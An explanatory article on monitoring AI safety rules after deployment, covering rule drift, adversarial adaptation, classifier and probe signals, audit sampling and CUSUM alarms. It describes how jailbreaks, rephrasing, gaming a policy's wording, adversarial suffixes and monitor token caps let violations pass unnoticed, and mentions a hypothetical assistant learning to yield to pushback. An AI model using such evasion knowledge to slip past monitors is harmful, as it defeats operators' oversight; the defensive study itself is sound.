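# Monitoring AI safety rules after deployment: detecting rule drift and adversarial adaptation

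## What a deployed rule set is and how it can fail

Companies that run AI services, such as chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents, set rules about what the service may help with. Software, with some help from people, applies those rules to more requests than any team could read. Monitoring after deployment means checking whether the rules still work as intended once the public is using the service. The company takes measurements from the running system, compares them with those from an earlier period when it believes the rules worked properly, and fixes the rules if they are working less well. Much of the theory comes from older research on malware detection and data streams, where models trained on past data have to handle newer data.

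### Policy, enforcement layer and traffic

A rule set consists of a written policy and an enforcement layer. The written policy is the natural-language statement of what the AI system may and may not do. The enforcement layer is everything that applies the policy in operation: classifiers, thresholds, trained refusals, system instructions and human review. Traffic is the requests, responses and actions that pass through the system.

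Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has this rule: "The assistant does not help anyone get into an account that belongs to someone else. It may help people who say they have lost access to their own." Those two sentences are the written policy, which no computer executes directly. In the enforcement layer, the operator has trained the model to refuse requests that break the rule and has added a line about accounts to the system instructions, the standing text the model receives before every conversation. The operator also runs a safety classifier, a second model that labels each request as allowed or violating. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks any request that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8. A few reviewers handle appeals. The traffic is what people type. They might include a man who has forgotten his email password, a mother who wants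 to read her daughter's messages, a novelist writing about a hacker, and a thief with a list of stolen addresses.

Operators combine safeguards because each one fails in some contexts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this "defence-in-depth" and gives the example of a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors.

Enforcement can differ from policy even before a service launches, because the policy's wording leaves gaps. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content under whatever policy its operator supplies, gives the example of a ban on "offensive content about protected groups". That wording is loose enough that a model can fall back on broad cultural associations about what counts as offensive. The mother in the account example is a similar case. The two sentences do not specify whether a twelve-year-old's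 account counts as someone else's, so the people who labelled the classifier's training data decided, perhaps without noticing.

### Adherence and rule drift

Let x be one item of traffic: a request, a request with its response, a whole conversation, or an action that an agent takes. Let Y be the system's verdict on the item, allowed or violating, and Y* the verdict that the written policy calls for. Adherence is the probability that the two agree on an item of current traffic:

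adherence(t) = P_t(Y = Y*)

The subscript t marks the date, since traffic changes from week to week. Rule drift is a fall in adherence over time, whatever its cause. The definition of adherence follows *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), which presents a method for correcting and monitoring safety classifiers.

In practice, the operator gets Y* from an audit, in which people or a trusted model label a sample of traffic against the written policy. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model as the judge and compared its labels with human labels on two public datasets. Agreement, corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect, was 0.838 on one dataset and 0.766 on the other. They note that a gain in measured adherence is a gain in agreement with the judge, and only indirectly with the policy. The same limitation applies to nearly every figure that monitoring produces.

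Writing adherence out as a sum over items makes it easier to find what can go wrong:

adherence(t) = Σ_x p_t(x) · p_t(y = C_t(x) | x)

Here p_t(x) is item x's share of traffic, C_t(x) is the enforcement layer's verdict on x, and p_t(y | x) is the probability that y is the right verdict for x. That last probability is 0 or 1 when the policy is clear and in between when it is ambiguous. The traffic, the right verdicts and the enforcement layer all depend on the date, and a change in any of them can lower adherence. Adversarial adaptation needs separate treatment because it changes the traffic in response to the enforcement layer.

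### Four causes of rule drift

Often only the mix of requests, p(x), changes, while the correct label for each request, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a large email provider suffers a breach, and thousands of people ask the chatbot how a stranger could have got into their mail. The policy allows those questions, but the classifier blocks many of them because its training data contained few like them. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured the opposite error on dated prompts from 2023. They trained a detector of jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model answer a request that its rules forbid) on the first month of data and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Their set-up assumes that the correct label of a given prompt never changes and that attackers do not write prompts to defeat the detector.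 But many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, so people were clearly adapting to the chatbots' refusals, even if they were not adapting to the detector.

The right answer can also change while the requests stay the same, which is a change in p(y | x). A policy revision causes this immediately. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect on 50,000 public posts from the social platform RedNotes that moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Revised rules with new exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. For a fine-tuned language model, average precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and average recall (the share of items deserving a label that receive it) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The researchers built the benchmark themselves from social-media posts, so the size of the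 drop may not carry over to a chatbot, though the mechanism should.

The right answer under a policy can change because the world changes, even if nobody edits the policy. For example, if banks started to confirm password resets with a six-digit code read over the telephone, a previously harmless script that asks a customer to read out a code could be used to steal accounts.

The technical literature uses inconsistent terms for this distinction. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" for a change in p(x) with p(y | x) fixed. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, whereas other work reserves the term for a change in p(y | x). The distinction matters more than the names because the two kinds of change require different data to detect. An operator can notice a shift in p(x) by comparing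 this month's requests with last month's. If only p(y | x) has changed, the requests look the same in both months, and the operator needs fresh labels to see the difference.

A component of the enforcement layer may change even when the requests and the right answers stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied linear probes, a kind of safety classifier that needs little compute and reads the internal activations of the chatbot's model. They set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with another release without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell to half or less in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B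 replaced the base model. An update from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B to the next instead cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%.

A common quality check, AUROC, would have passed all 18. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while harmful prompts drop below the fixed threshold. The update that halved detection also cut false alarms to roughly a twentieth of their former rate, so an operator counting user complaints might have mistaken the change for an improvement. Shire and Kim worked with small open models and make no claim about any deployed service. They assume that an operator would leave the threshold unchanged through an update.

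Finally, people may change their behaviour in response to the rules so that violations pass them, which is called adversarial adaptation. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) distinguishes it from ordinary drift in three ways: only the malicious items change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and it is meant to defeat that classifier. In the notation above, p_t(x) now depends on C. For example, the thief with the stolen addresses finds that the chatbot refuses "get into this account", tries eleven other phrasings, and posts the one that worked. Unlike drift caused by a breach at an email provider, this drift can also change in response to the operator's repairs to the classifier. Most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the classifier, according to the same paper.

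### Evasion and gaming

People who adapt to a rule can get past it in two ways. The first is outright evasion, in which the request still breaks the written policy but the enforcement layer fails to recognise the violation. For example, someone translates the request into a language that the classifier handles badly, or hides it inside a story. An auditor who reads the request will mark it as violating, so Y and Y* differ and adherence falls.

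Gaming means following a rule's wording in a way that defeats its purpose. The invented policy allows help for people who "say they have lost access to their own" account, and the thief soon starts every conversation by saying so. The policy's wording permits the chatbot to help, and it does. An auditor who follows that wording will mark the item as allowed, so Y equals Y* and measured adherence doesn't change, even though strangers are getting into other people's mail. If the auditor is told to judge by purpose, and can read far enough to see the user ask whose name is on the account, the same conversation becomes a missed violation. Whether gaming shows up as rule drift therefore depends on how the operator tells its auditors to determine Y*.

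It also matters whether the item being judged is a single message or a whole conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users get harmful outputs by rephrasing requests or by breaking them into smaller steps. A rephrased request is still a violation on its own, but the policy may allow each of the smaller steps, and the harm appears only when someone puts them together. Conversations can raise this difficulty even without an adversary. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for users in distress, where the signs of risk may emerge only over time. The verdict on each message could be defensible even though the conversation as a whole was handled wrongly.

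### Misses, over-blocking and base rates

A missed violation, or false negative, is a violating item that the enforcement layer lets through. Over-blocking is refusing or blocking items that the written policy allows, and each such item is a false positive. Sandoval and Topcu point out that a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing a violation, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless.

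How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that violates the policy. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 violate the policy, a base rate of 0.1%. Its classifier catches 98% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other 999,000 requests. Then an update or a new jailbreak lowers the catch rate to 90%.

| Per day | Catch rate 98% | Catch rate 90% |
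|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 980 | 900 |
| Missed violations | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 999 |
| All blocks | 1,979 | 1,899 |
| Adherence | 99.898% | 99.890% |

Five times as much harmful material now gets through, but the figures an operator has readily available barely change. Blocks fall by 4%, which could also happen on a quiet weekend. Overall adherence drops by only 0.008 percentage points, because the average is dominated by 999,000 harmless requests. Overall adherence is still a sound definition, but it is a poor way to monitor rare violations, so the operator has to estimate misses and over-blocking separately. Misses are also hard to find. They make up about one in 50,000 of the roughly 998,000 allowed requests before the change and one in 10,000 after it, so an audit of a few thousand allowed requests would most likely find none.

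The low base rate also means that reviewers see many mistaken blocks. The classifier wrongly blocks only one harmless request in a thousand, but slightly more than half of its blocks are mistakes (999 of 1,979). If violations rose to 10,000 a day and the classifier performed as before, mistakes would make up only 9% of blocks. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses the term "prior probability shift" for a change in class proportions alone. A reviewer who saw the share of mistaken blocks fall from half to a tenth could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier had improved.

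### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

With enough test prompts, an operator can measure a catch rate before release as precisely as it needs to. The result holds for those prompts, under that version of the policy and that build of the enforcement layer.

Test results may not accurately reflect how the service behaves, even on the day of release. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared safety scores across test formats, including multiple-choice questions and setups in which software runs the model as an agent. Scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and the score in one format did not predict how much the score would differ in another.

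The system itself can change after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers future models that keep learning from their users. Its hypothetical example is CodeBot, a coding assistant whose users push back when it refuses, most of them for honest reasons. CodeBot learns that giving way tends to please people, and it refuses less often even though no one has attacked it. The essay acknowledges that this kind of learning had not reached frontier models at scale, and says that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. That is too optimistic for a rule set, since the detector that Piet and colleagues tested was frozen throughout and its miss rate still rose more than twentyfold.

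Adversarial adaptation is the hardest of the four causes to test for before release, because the public has had nothing to adapt to yet. Hired testers can simulate it, but only as far as their number, time and imagination allow.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave an example from limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Staff observed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. It explained that the conditions in which models are tested "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use".

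## The signals that live traffic gives and what each one misses

An operator can check many metrics from a running service for rule drift, and most can be collected without anyone reading requests. Each metric changes in response to some failures but not others, and very few change when the rules start missing a small number of additional violations.

### Block rate

The simplest signal is the block rate, the share of requests that the enforcement layer refuses. The operator can calculate it within minutes and without labels. Splitting the rate by rule and by user group helps because a change in one part can be hard to see in the total. If an update breaks the rule on account access, blocks under that rule may drop to zero while the total falls by a few per cent. If the classifier starts mistaking ordinary Portuguese requests for violations, blocks rise among Portuguese speakers.

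A change in the block rate can have several explanations. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, a study of how platforms could report their error rates under EU law, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that hate-speech takedowns may rise because there is more hate speech, moderators are doing more, or the policy has changed.

A new attack that always gets past the classifier doesn't change the number of blocks. Suppose someone posts a phrasing that the classifier never recognises, and the invented chatbot, which blocks 1,979 requests a day, starts getting 80 extra attacks a day that use it. Missed violations rise from 20 to 100 a day, but blocks stay at 1,979. In the earlier example, the fall in the classifier's catch rate at least reduced blocks by 80 a day. The new attack leaves no such trace because, as Sandoval and Topcu note, harm that slips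 past the classifier appears as passed traffic.

### Classifier scores

The classifier also scores the requests it lets through, so the distribution of scores holds more information than the number of blocks. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares recent scores with a frozen set from a reference period, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

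KS = max_s |F_recent(s) − F_ref(s)|

F_recent(s) is the share of recent scores at or below s, and F_ref(s) is the corresponding share for the reference period. If 90% of reference scores were at or below 0.2 and only 82% of recent scores are, KS is at least 0.08.

An update that shifts the scores will usually raise the KS statistic. In the worst case that Shire and Kim measured, so many more harmless prompts crossed the threshold that the score distributions before and after the update differed there by at least 0.14, although AUROC barely changed. A change in what people ask about also raises KS, even if the classifier handles the new requests well. Leong states that the experiments measure detection of a changed score distribution, not of lost accuracy, so someone still has to read some requests after an alarm.

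Rare attacks barely change KS. Adding 80 requests to a million can move it by at most 0.00008, while two ordinary days of a million requests each typically differ by chance by about 0.001. KS also stays the same when the right answers change but the requests do not, as with the telephone codes in the banking example.

### Checking the classifier with another model

An operator can run a second classifier, which Leong calls a canary, on the same requests and count how often the two scores differ widely. An attacker who has adjusted a text until one classifier scores it as harmless may never have tried it on the other. One pair in Leong's tests flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first classifier. Attacks that fool both models produce no disagreement, and an attacker who knows about the canary can adjust a text against both at once. The count can also rise without an attack, for instance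 when one model handles a dialect badly.

Sandoval and Topcu's method estimates the classifier's own error. They train small models on the classifier's internal activations, using examples labelled under the operator's policy, to estimate the probability that each verdict is correct. One model handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones. Let S be the estimated probability for an item, and let A equal 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The estimates are calibrated if, among items with S = 0.9, exactly 90% of verdicts are correct, and likewise for every other value. Averaging over all the items with a given verdict then gives

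E[S | verdict] = P(A = 1 | verdict)

For "safe" verdicts, one minus this average is the share of passed items that are violations. The operator can calculate this share without labelling any of that day's traffic.

The equation holds only if the estimates are calibrated on current traffic, and drift can make that calibration wrong. If the estimator scores a new attack as a correctly passed request, the average does not change. Low base rates are also a problem. On the researchers' test data, where violations were far more common than in the invented service, the typical gap between estimated and actual correctness was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. In the invented service, misses make up only 0.002% of passed requests, so an error of one percentage point in a consistent direction would be 500 times as large as the miss rate the operator is trying to measure. A sudden change in the estimates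 may still be informative, even if their level is not.

The method also requires access to the classifier's internals. An operator who rents a classifier may get only its score, and the violations a classifier misses tend to get high-confidence "safe" scores. On one dataset, Sandoval and Topcu's full method recovered 70% of the violations that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier had missed, while a version that used only the score recovered 22%.

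### Empty and invalid outputs

Some monitors are language models that reason before they give a score. To limit cost, operators cap the tokens (word fragments) a monitor may produce, and the hidden reasoning can use up the cap before any score appears. Leong describes how software then records a default score in place of the empty reply. With a cap of 16 tokens, three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts.

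For benign prompts, o3 gave a valid score half the time at a cap of about 46 tokens. For harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix (a string that an algorithm has optimised to fool a classifier), it needed a cap of about 117. Leong did not separate the effects of harmful content, length and the suffix itself. A cap of 80 tokens would have looked adequate in a test on ordinary requests but failed on many of the attacks. Those attacks pass if the default score is below the blocking threshold.

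Counting a monitor's empty and malformed replies takes almost no effort and requires no labels, provided that the software records them as failures. The count misses well-formed scores that are wrong.

### Probe prompts and the effect of updates

Probe prompts are a fixed set of test inputs that the operator repeatedly sends to the live system. (They are unrelated to the linear probes in the previous section.) Because the inputs stay the same, a lasting change in the outputs suggests that the system has changed.

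*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that may be behind it, including further training, edited system instructions, compression of the model's weights and replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original. An operator that builds on another company's model may not be told about any of these. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found 37 suspected changes by querying 189 live model endpoints every hour for more than four months. When the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes, two replied that they could not share details. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that faults introduced by a provider's update can go undetected until users complain, and recommends running the tests after every update, however minor.

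Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, give a statistic for comparing consecutive versions:

D = P[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In practice, D is the share of test requests whose outcome changes after an update. Suppose an updated chatbot answers 20 of 1,000 probe prompts that it used to refuse, and refuses 20 others that it used to answer. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 4% and the operator has 40 requests to read. The changes may be improvements, so a value above zero does not necessarily indicate a fault. Language models can also respond differently to the same input, so the operator should run the old version twice to measure D when nothing has changed.

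Abbas and colleagues warn that D does not register a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so they recommend scoring answers for correctness as well. For example, if a chatbot used to direct people to the official password-reset page and now explains how to guess security questions, D registers no change because the chatbot answered both times. D is also defined over real traffic but estimated on a test set, so an attack missing from the set cannot affect the estimate. If the system does not change, D is zero whatever happens outside it. D would have been zero for Piet and colleagues' frozen detector throughout the nine months in which the detector's miss rate climbed.

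### What users do and report

Repeated rephrasing can be a sign that someone is trying to get round a refusal. For example, a thief might send a dozen similar requests from one account within a few minutes. If one of them passes, it is a good candidate for review. Software can find such runs without labelled data. However, legitimate users also rephrase requests that the chatbot wrongly refuses, such as a man who has forgotten his own password, so a rise in rephrasing may reflect over-blocking. This method misses attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts or paste in a prompt that somebody else has perfected. It also requires logs that link requests to accounts, which privacy rules may limit.

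Appeals can reveal only over-blocking, because nobody appeals an answer they wanted. If 2% of the 999 people whom the chatbot wrongly blocks each day appeal, reviewers get about 20 valid appeals a day, which is enough to notice a rule that has started to misfire badly. The overturn rate, the share of appealed blocks that reviewers reverse, is harder to interpret because it falls if the classifier improves but also if more violators appeal. Operators have few outside figures to compare theirs with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites research that found little public information on whether AI developers even offer appeals.

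User reports could in principle reveal missed violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) states that users of Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, under-report many harms, that some do not report material they went looking for, and that rare violations attract too few reports to analyse. Across policies, the measured share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. User reports probably reveal even less about a chatbot, because often the only person who sees a harmful answer is the one who asked for it. A victim whose email account was stolen may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Requests for feedback also produce biased samples. A participant in NIST's workshops said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they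 are unhappy.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and public forums can give the operator a prompt to test. One confirmed prompt proves that a violation can get through, but not how many do. A month without reports is weak evidence of safety, since someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it private. Confusion about where to send findings also delays reports. Another workshop participant was unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a conventional security vulnerability.

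The table compares the ten signals. Its delays are rough figures for a service like the invented one, measured from when the problem starts to affect the signal.

| Signal | What moves it | What leaves it unchanged | Labels needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate by rule and user group | More violations of a known kind; harmless lookalikes; a broken rule | Extra attacks that all pass | None | Minutes |
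| Distribution of classifier scores | New mix of requests; an update that shifts scores | Rare attacks; a change only in the right answers | None | Minutes to hours |
| Disagreement between two classifiers | Attacks tuned to one of them; text that one handles badly | Attacks that fool both | None | Minutes |
| Estimated error of the classifier | Items that resemble its past mistakes | Mistakes unlike those in the estimator's training data | For training and recalibration | Minutes to hours |
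| Invalid or empty monitor outputs | Tight token caps; long or adversarial inputs; outages | Well-formed but wrong scores | None | Minutes |
| Results on probe prompts | Changes to the system | New attacks; changes in traffic | None for D; a correct answer per prompt to score accuracy | Until the next run |
| Repeated rephrasing from one account | Trial and error by attackers or by wrongly blocked users | Copied prompts; attempts spread over accounts | None | Minutes to hours |
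| Appeals and overturned decisions | Over-blocking; people's readiness to appeal | Missed violations | A reviewer's decision on each appeal | Days |
| User reports | Harm that people notice and object to | Harm that the user wanted or that victims cannot trace | Confirmation of each report | Days to weeks |
| Bug bounties and public forums | Methods that someone discloses | Methods that people keep private | Confirmation of each finding | Days to months |

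### Why reviewing flagged items is not enough

None of these signals gives a reliable count of missed violations. To get one, someone has to label traffic against the written policy, and what the operator can learn depends on which items are labeled.

Reviewers usually work on items that the classifier has flagged. A random sample of those gives a good estimate of precision, the share of flagged items that are violations. For the invented service, precision is 980 out of 1,979, or just under 50%, both before and after the 80 new attacks. But the attacks cut recall, the share of all violations that the classifier catches, from 98% to about 91%. Reviewers can't detect this drop from flagged items alone, because the classifier caught every violation among them, so recall calculated from those items is always 100%.

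A filter's accuracy, precision and recall can differ widely. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues applied a simple keyword filter to 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of which human annotators had judged toxic. The filter agreed with the annotators on nearly 95% of comments (accuracy), and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic (precision), but it found only a third of the toxic comments (recall). To estimate recall, the operator has to look for violations among the items the filter let through.

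### How many passed items an audit needs

A random audit of 10,000 of the invented service's passed items finds an average of 10,000 × 20 / 998,000 ≈ 0.2 misses before the new attacks and 1 after they begin. The chance of finding none is 82% before and 37% after, so a clean audit does little to show whether the attacks have begun.

A larger audit can put a ceiling on the miss rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random items include no misses is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the operator needs a clean audit large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

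(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team must audit about 30,000 items and find no misses, which takes 500 hours at one minute per item. Even if the rate is still the original 1 in 50,000, an audit of that size has a 45% chance of finding at least one miss and therefore failing the test.

Estimating the violation rate takes far more labels than bounding it. Wei and colleagues aim for an estimate within 20% of the true rate with 95% probability. When violations are rare, simple random sampling then requires labeling about 96/p items, where p is the violation rate. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, that is 4.8 million items, or nearly five days of everything the invented service allows.

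Language models can label at this scale. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for a typical policy area, which lets it detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in the share of views that go to violating content. Pinterest does not publish how common violations are. At 50,000 labels a day, the invented service would find about 7 misses in an ordinary week and 35 in a week with the new attacks, if its labeller made no mistakes.

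Labellers do make mistakes, and when violations are rare the false positives dominate. Dobi and colleagues write the measured rate as

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

where θ is the true rate of violations in the audited traffic, r is the share of violations that the labeller recognises, and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as violations. If f is 0.1%, an audit of 10,000 passed items produces about 10 false alarms, alongside 0.2 real misses before the attacks and 1 after them. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction, θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f), but the operator would have to know f to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. It is easier to have a person check the ten or so items that the labeller marks in each audit. That removes the false alarms, though it does nothing about violations that the labeller fails to mark.

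### Stratified sampling

An operator can learn more from the same number of labels by auditing a larger share of items where misses are likely. In stratified sampling, it divides passed items into groups (strata), usually by classifier score, and audits a random sample from each. To estimate the total number of missed violations, it multiplies the share of violations in each sample by the size of the stratum and adds up the results.

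Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's passed requests, about 10,000, have scores just below the blocking threshold, and that they include 16 of the 20 misses. The other 988,000 requests have low scores and include the other 4. The operator audits 5,000 requests from each group and finds about 8 misses in the high-scoring one. Since it audited half of that group, it estimates that the group contains about 16. A simple random audit of 10,000 passed requests would have found only 0.2 misses on average.

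Wei and colleagues found that the best version of stratified sampling reduced labelling by up to half in their simulation. They recommend strata of equal size and a small pilot sample to decide how many labels each stratum should get. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still label random samples from every stratum.

Pinterest uses a related method that sets each item's chance of selection from its number of views and its risk score. Analysts then give less weight to the items that were more likely to be selected. At the same labelling budget, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues,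 raising the score to the fourth power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

Both methods save labels only to the extent that missed violations score higher than harmless requests, and attackers try to prevent that. If the 80 new attacks on the chatbot all get low scores, they join the stratum of 988,000 requests, which now contains 84 misses. The operator labels 5,000 requests from that stratum and will find none of the misses about 65% of the time, in which case the estimate stays near 16 misses a day. If the operator does find one, it counts as 988,000 / 5,000 ≈ 198 misses, and the estimate jumps to more than 200, although the true figure is 100. The estimates are correct on average over many audits, but on any one day the operator is likely to see either no change or an apparent emergency based on a single request.

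## Theory of detection: how an alarm trades delay against false alarms

Every signal from a live service varies from day to day, so an operator needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. A more sensitive rule catches real failures sooner but raises more false alarms. Statisticians worked out much of the theory of this trade-off for factory production, and some of their results are exact.

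### Why repeated significance tests fail

A significance test gives a p-value: the probability, if nothing has changed, of data at least as unusual as those observed. Suppose the operator tests each day's block count separately and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

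The chance of a false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days. A stricter level of 1% only delays false alarms, since the chance of one within a year is still 97%.

Pooling all the data since release and repeating the test every day doesn't solve the problem either. False alarms accumulate more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but the pooled average of a random stream will eventually cross any fixed significance limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this effect with streams of up to 1,000 values, using a standard lower confidence bound for the mean that was designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they computed it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of streams in which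 it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

The operator could instead divide a total error budget of 5% among all future tests. For example, the test on day i could use a level of 5% × 6/(π²i²), because these levels add up to 5% over an unlimited number of days. By day 30, however, the level is about 0.003%, and only a drastic change would produce a p-value that low. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections greatly reduce power, the chance of detecting a real change, because they ignore the overlap between the tests.

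### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations that are too small to be convincing individually. Let x_t be the number of blocks on day t, and let μ₀ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the daily count in the reference period. To detect a fall, the operator computes

z_t = (μ₀ − x_t) / σ

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

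and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each day makes the sum drift back to zero while nothing is wrong. The sum can't go below zero, so a good month does not build up credit that would hide a later failure.

The usual value of k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the method from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without the change. If z is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean moves from 0 to δ, the logarithm of that ratio for one observation is

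δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

With k = δ/2, the amount added each day is therefore proportional to that day's evidence for a change.

### An alarm for the invented service

In the earlier example, the classifier's catch rate drops from 98% to 90% and the invented service's blocks fall from 1,979 to 1,899 a day. If the only variation is the random arrival of independent requests, the count has a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √1,979 ≈ 44.5. A fall of 80 is then 1.8 standard deviations, so k = 0.9. Here is one possible week with h = 4, in which the catch rate drops on day 3:

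| Day | Blocks | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,960 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,010 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,905 | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1,880 | 2.22 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 1,930 | 1.10 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 1,890 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| 7 | 1,870 | 2.45 | 4.94 |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of reduced detection, although no single count was more than 2.5 standard deviations below normal.

To find how long an alarm takes on average, the operator can use Siegmund's approximation, as given by Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*:

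ARL = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of days until an alarm. Δ is the average daily change in the sum before the floor at zero applies. It is −k if nothing has changed and δ − k after a shift of δ. When Δ is 0, the ARL is b².

With k = 0.9, a false alarm comes every 6,737 days on average, or about 18 years, and detecting the fall takes 5.1 days on average. Real traffic is less regular. If ordinary events make the count vary by 5% from day to day, the standard deviation is 99 and the same fall is only 0.8 standard deviations. With k = 0.4 and h still at 4, a false alarm comes every 179 days on average and detection takes 9.8 days. Adding the Poisson variation to the 5% lengthens the delay to about 11 days.

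If the operator designed the alarm for Poisson noise but the true variation was 5%, the expected time between false alarms would shrink from 18 years to about 23 days. Smaller shifts take longer to detect. In the Poisson case, an alarm designed for a fall of 80 blocks takes 27 days on average to detect a fall of 40, and 244 days to detect a fall of 20.

Weekly cycles can also cause false alarms. Suppose blocks are 10% lower at weekends and the operator compares every day with the weekday average, using the settings for 5% variation. Each weekend day adds about 1.6 to the sum, and each weekday subtracts about 0.4. The sum reaches 3.2 after the first weekend, falls to 1.2 by Friday and reaches 4.4 on the second Sunday, so the alarm goes off even though the rules are working as before. Comparing Sundays with earlier Sundays avoids this but requires several weeks of reference data.

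### The least achievable delay

A different formula could not do much better than CUSUM on the same data. Let T be the time of the alarm and ν the time of the change. Lorden proposed in 1971 to compare all procedures whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ, by their worst-case average delay:

sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x_1, …, x_(ν−1)]

This is the average delay for the least favourable date of change and the least favourable data before it. The superscript plus means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts Lorden's proof that CUSUM achieves the smallest possible value in the limit as false alarms become rare. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

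The size of the minimum follows from two results in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). If CUSUM adds up log likelihood ratios and raises an alarm at a threshold c, the average time to a false alarm exceeds e^c. The average delay grows roughly as c/I, where I is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions). For large γ, this gives

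least worst-case delay ≈ ln γ / I

For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, I = δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long. Reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay. Making them ten times rarer adds about ln 10 / I, which is 1.4 days for the invented service with Poisson noise and 7.2 days with 5% variation. In the second case, raising h from 4 to 6.8 increases the time between false alarms from 179 days to about five years, and the delay from 10 days to 17.

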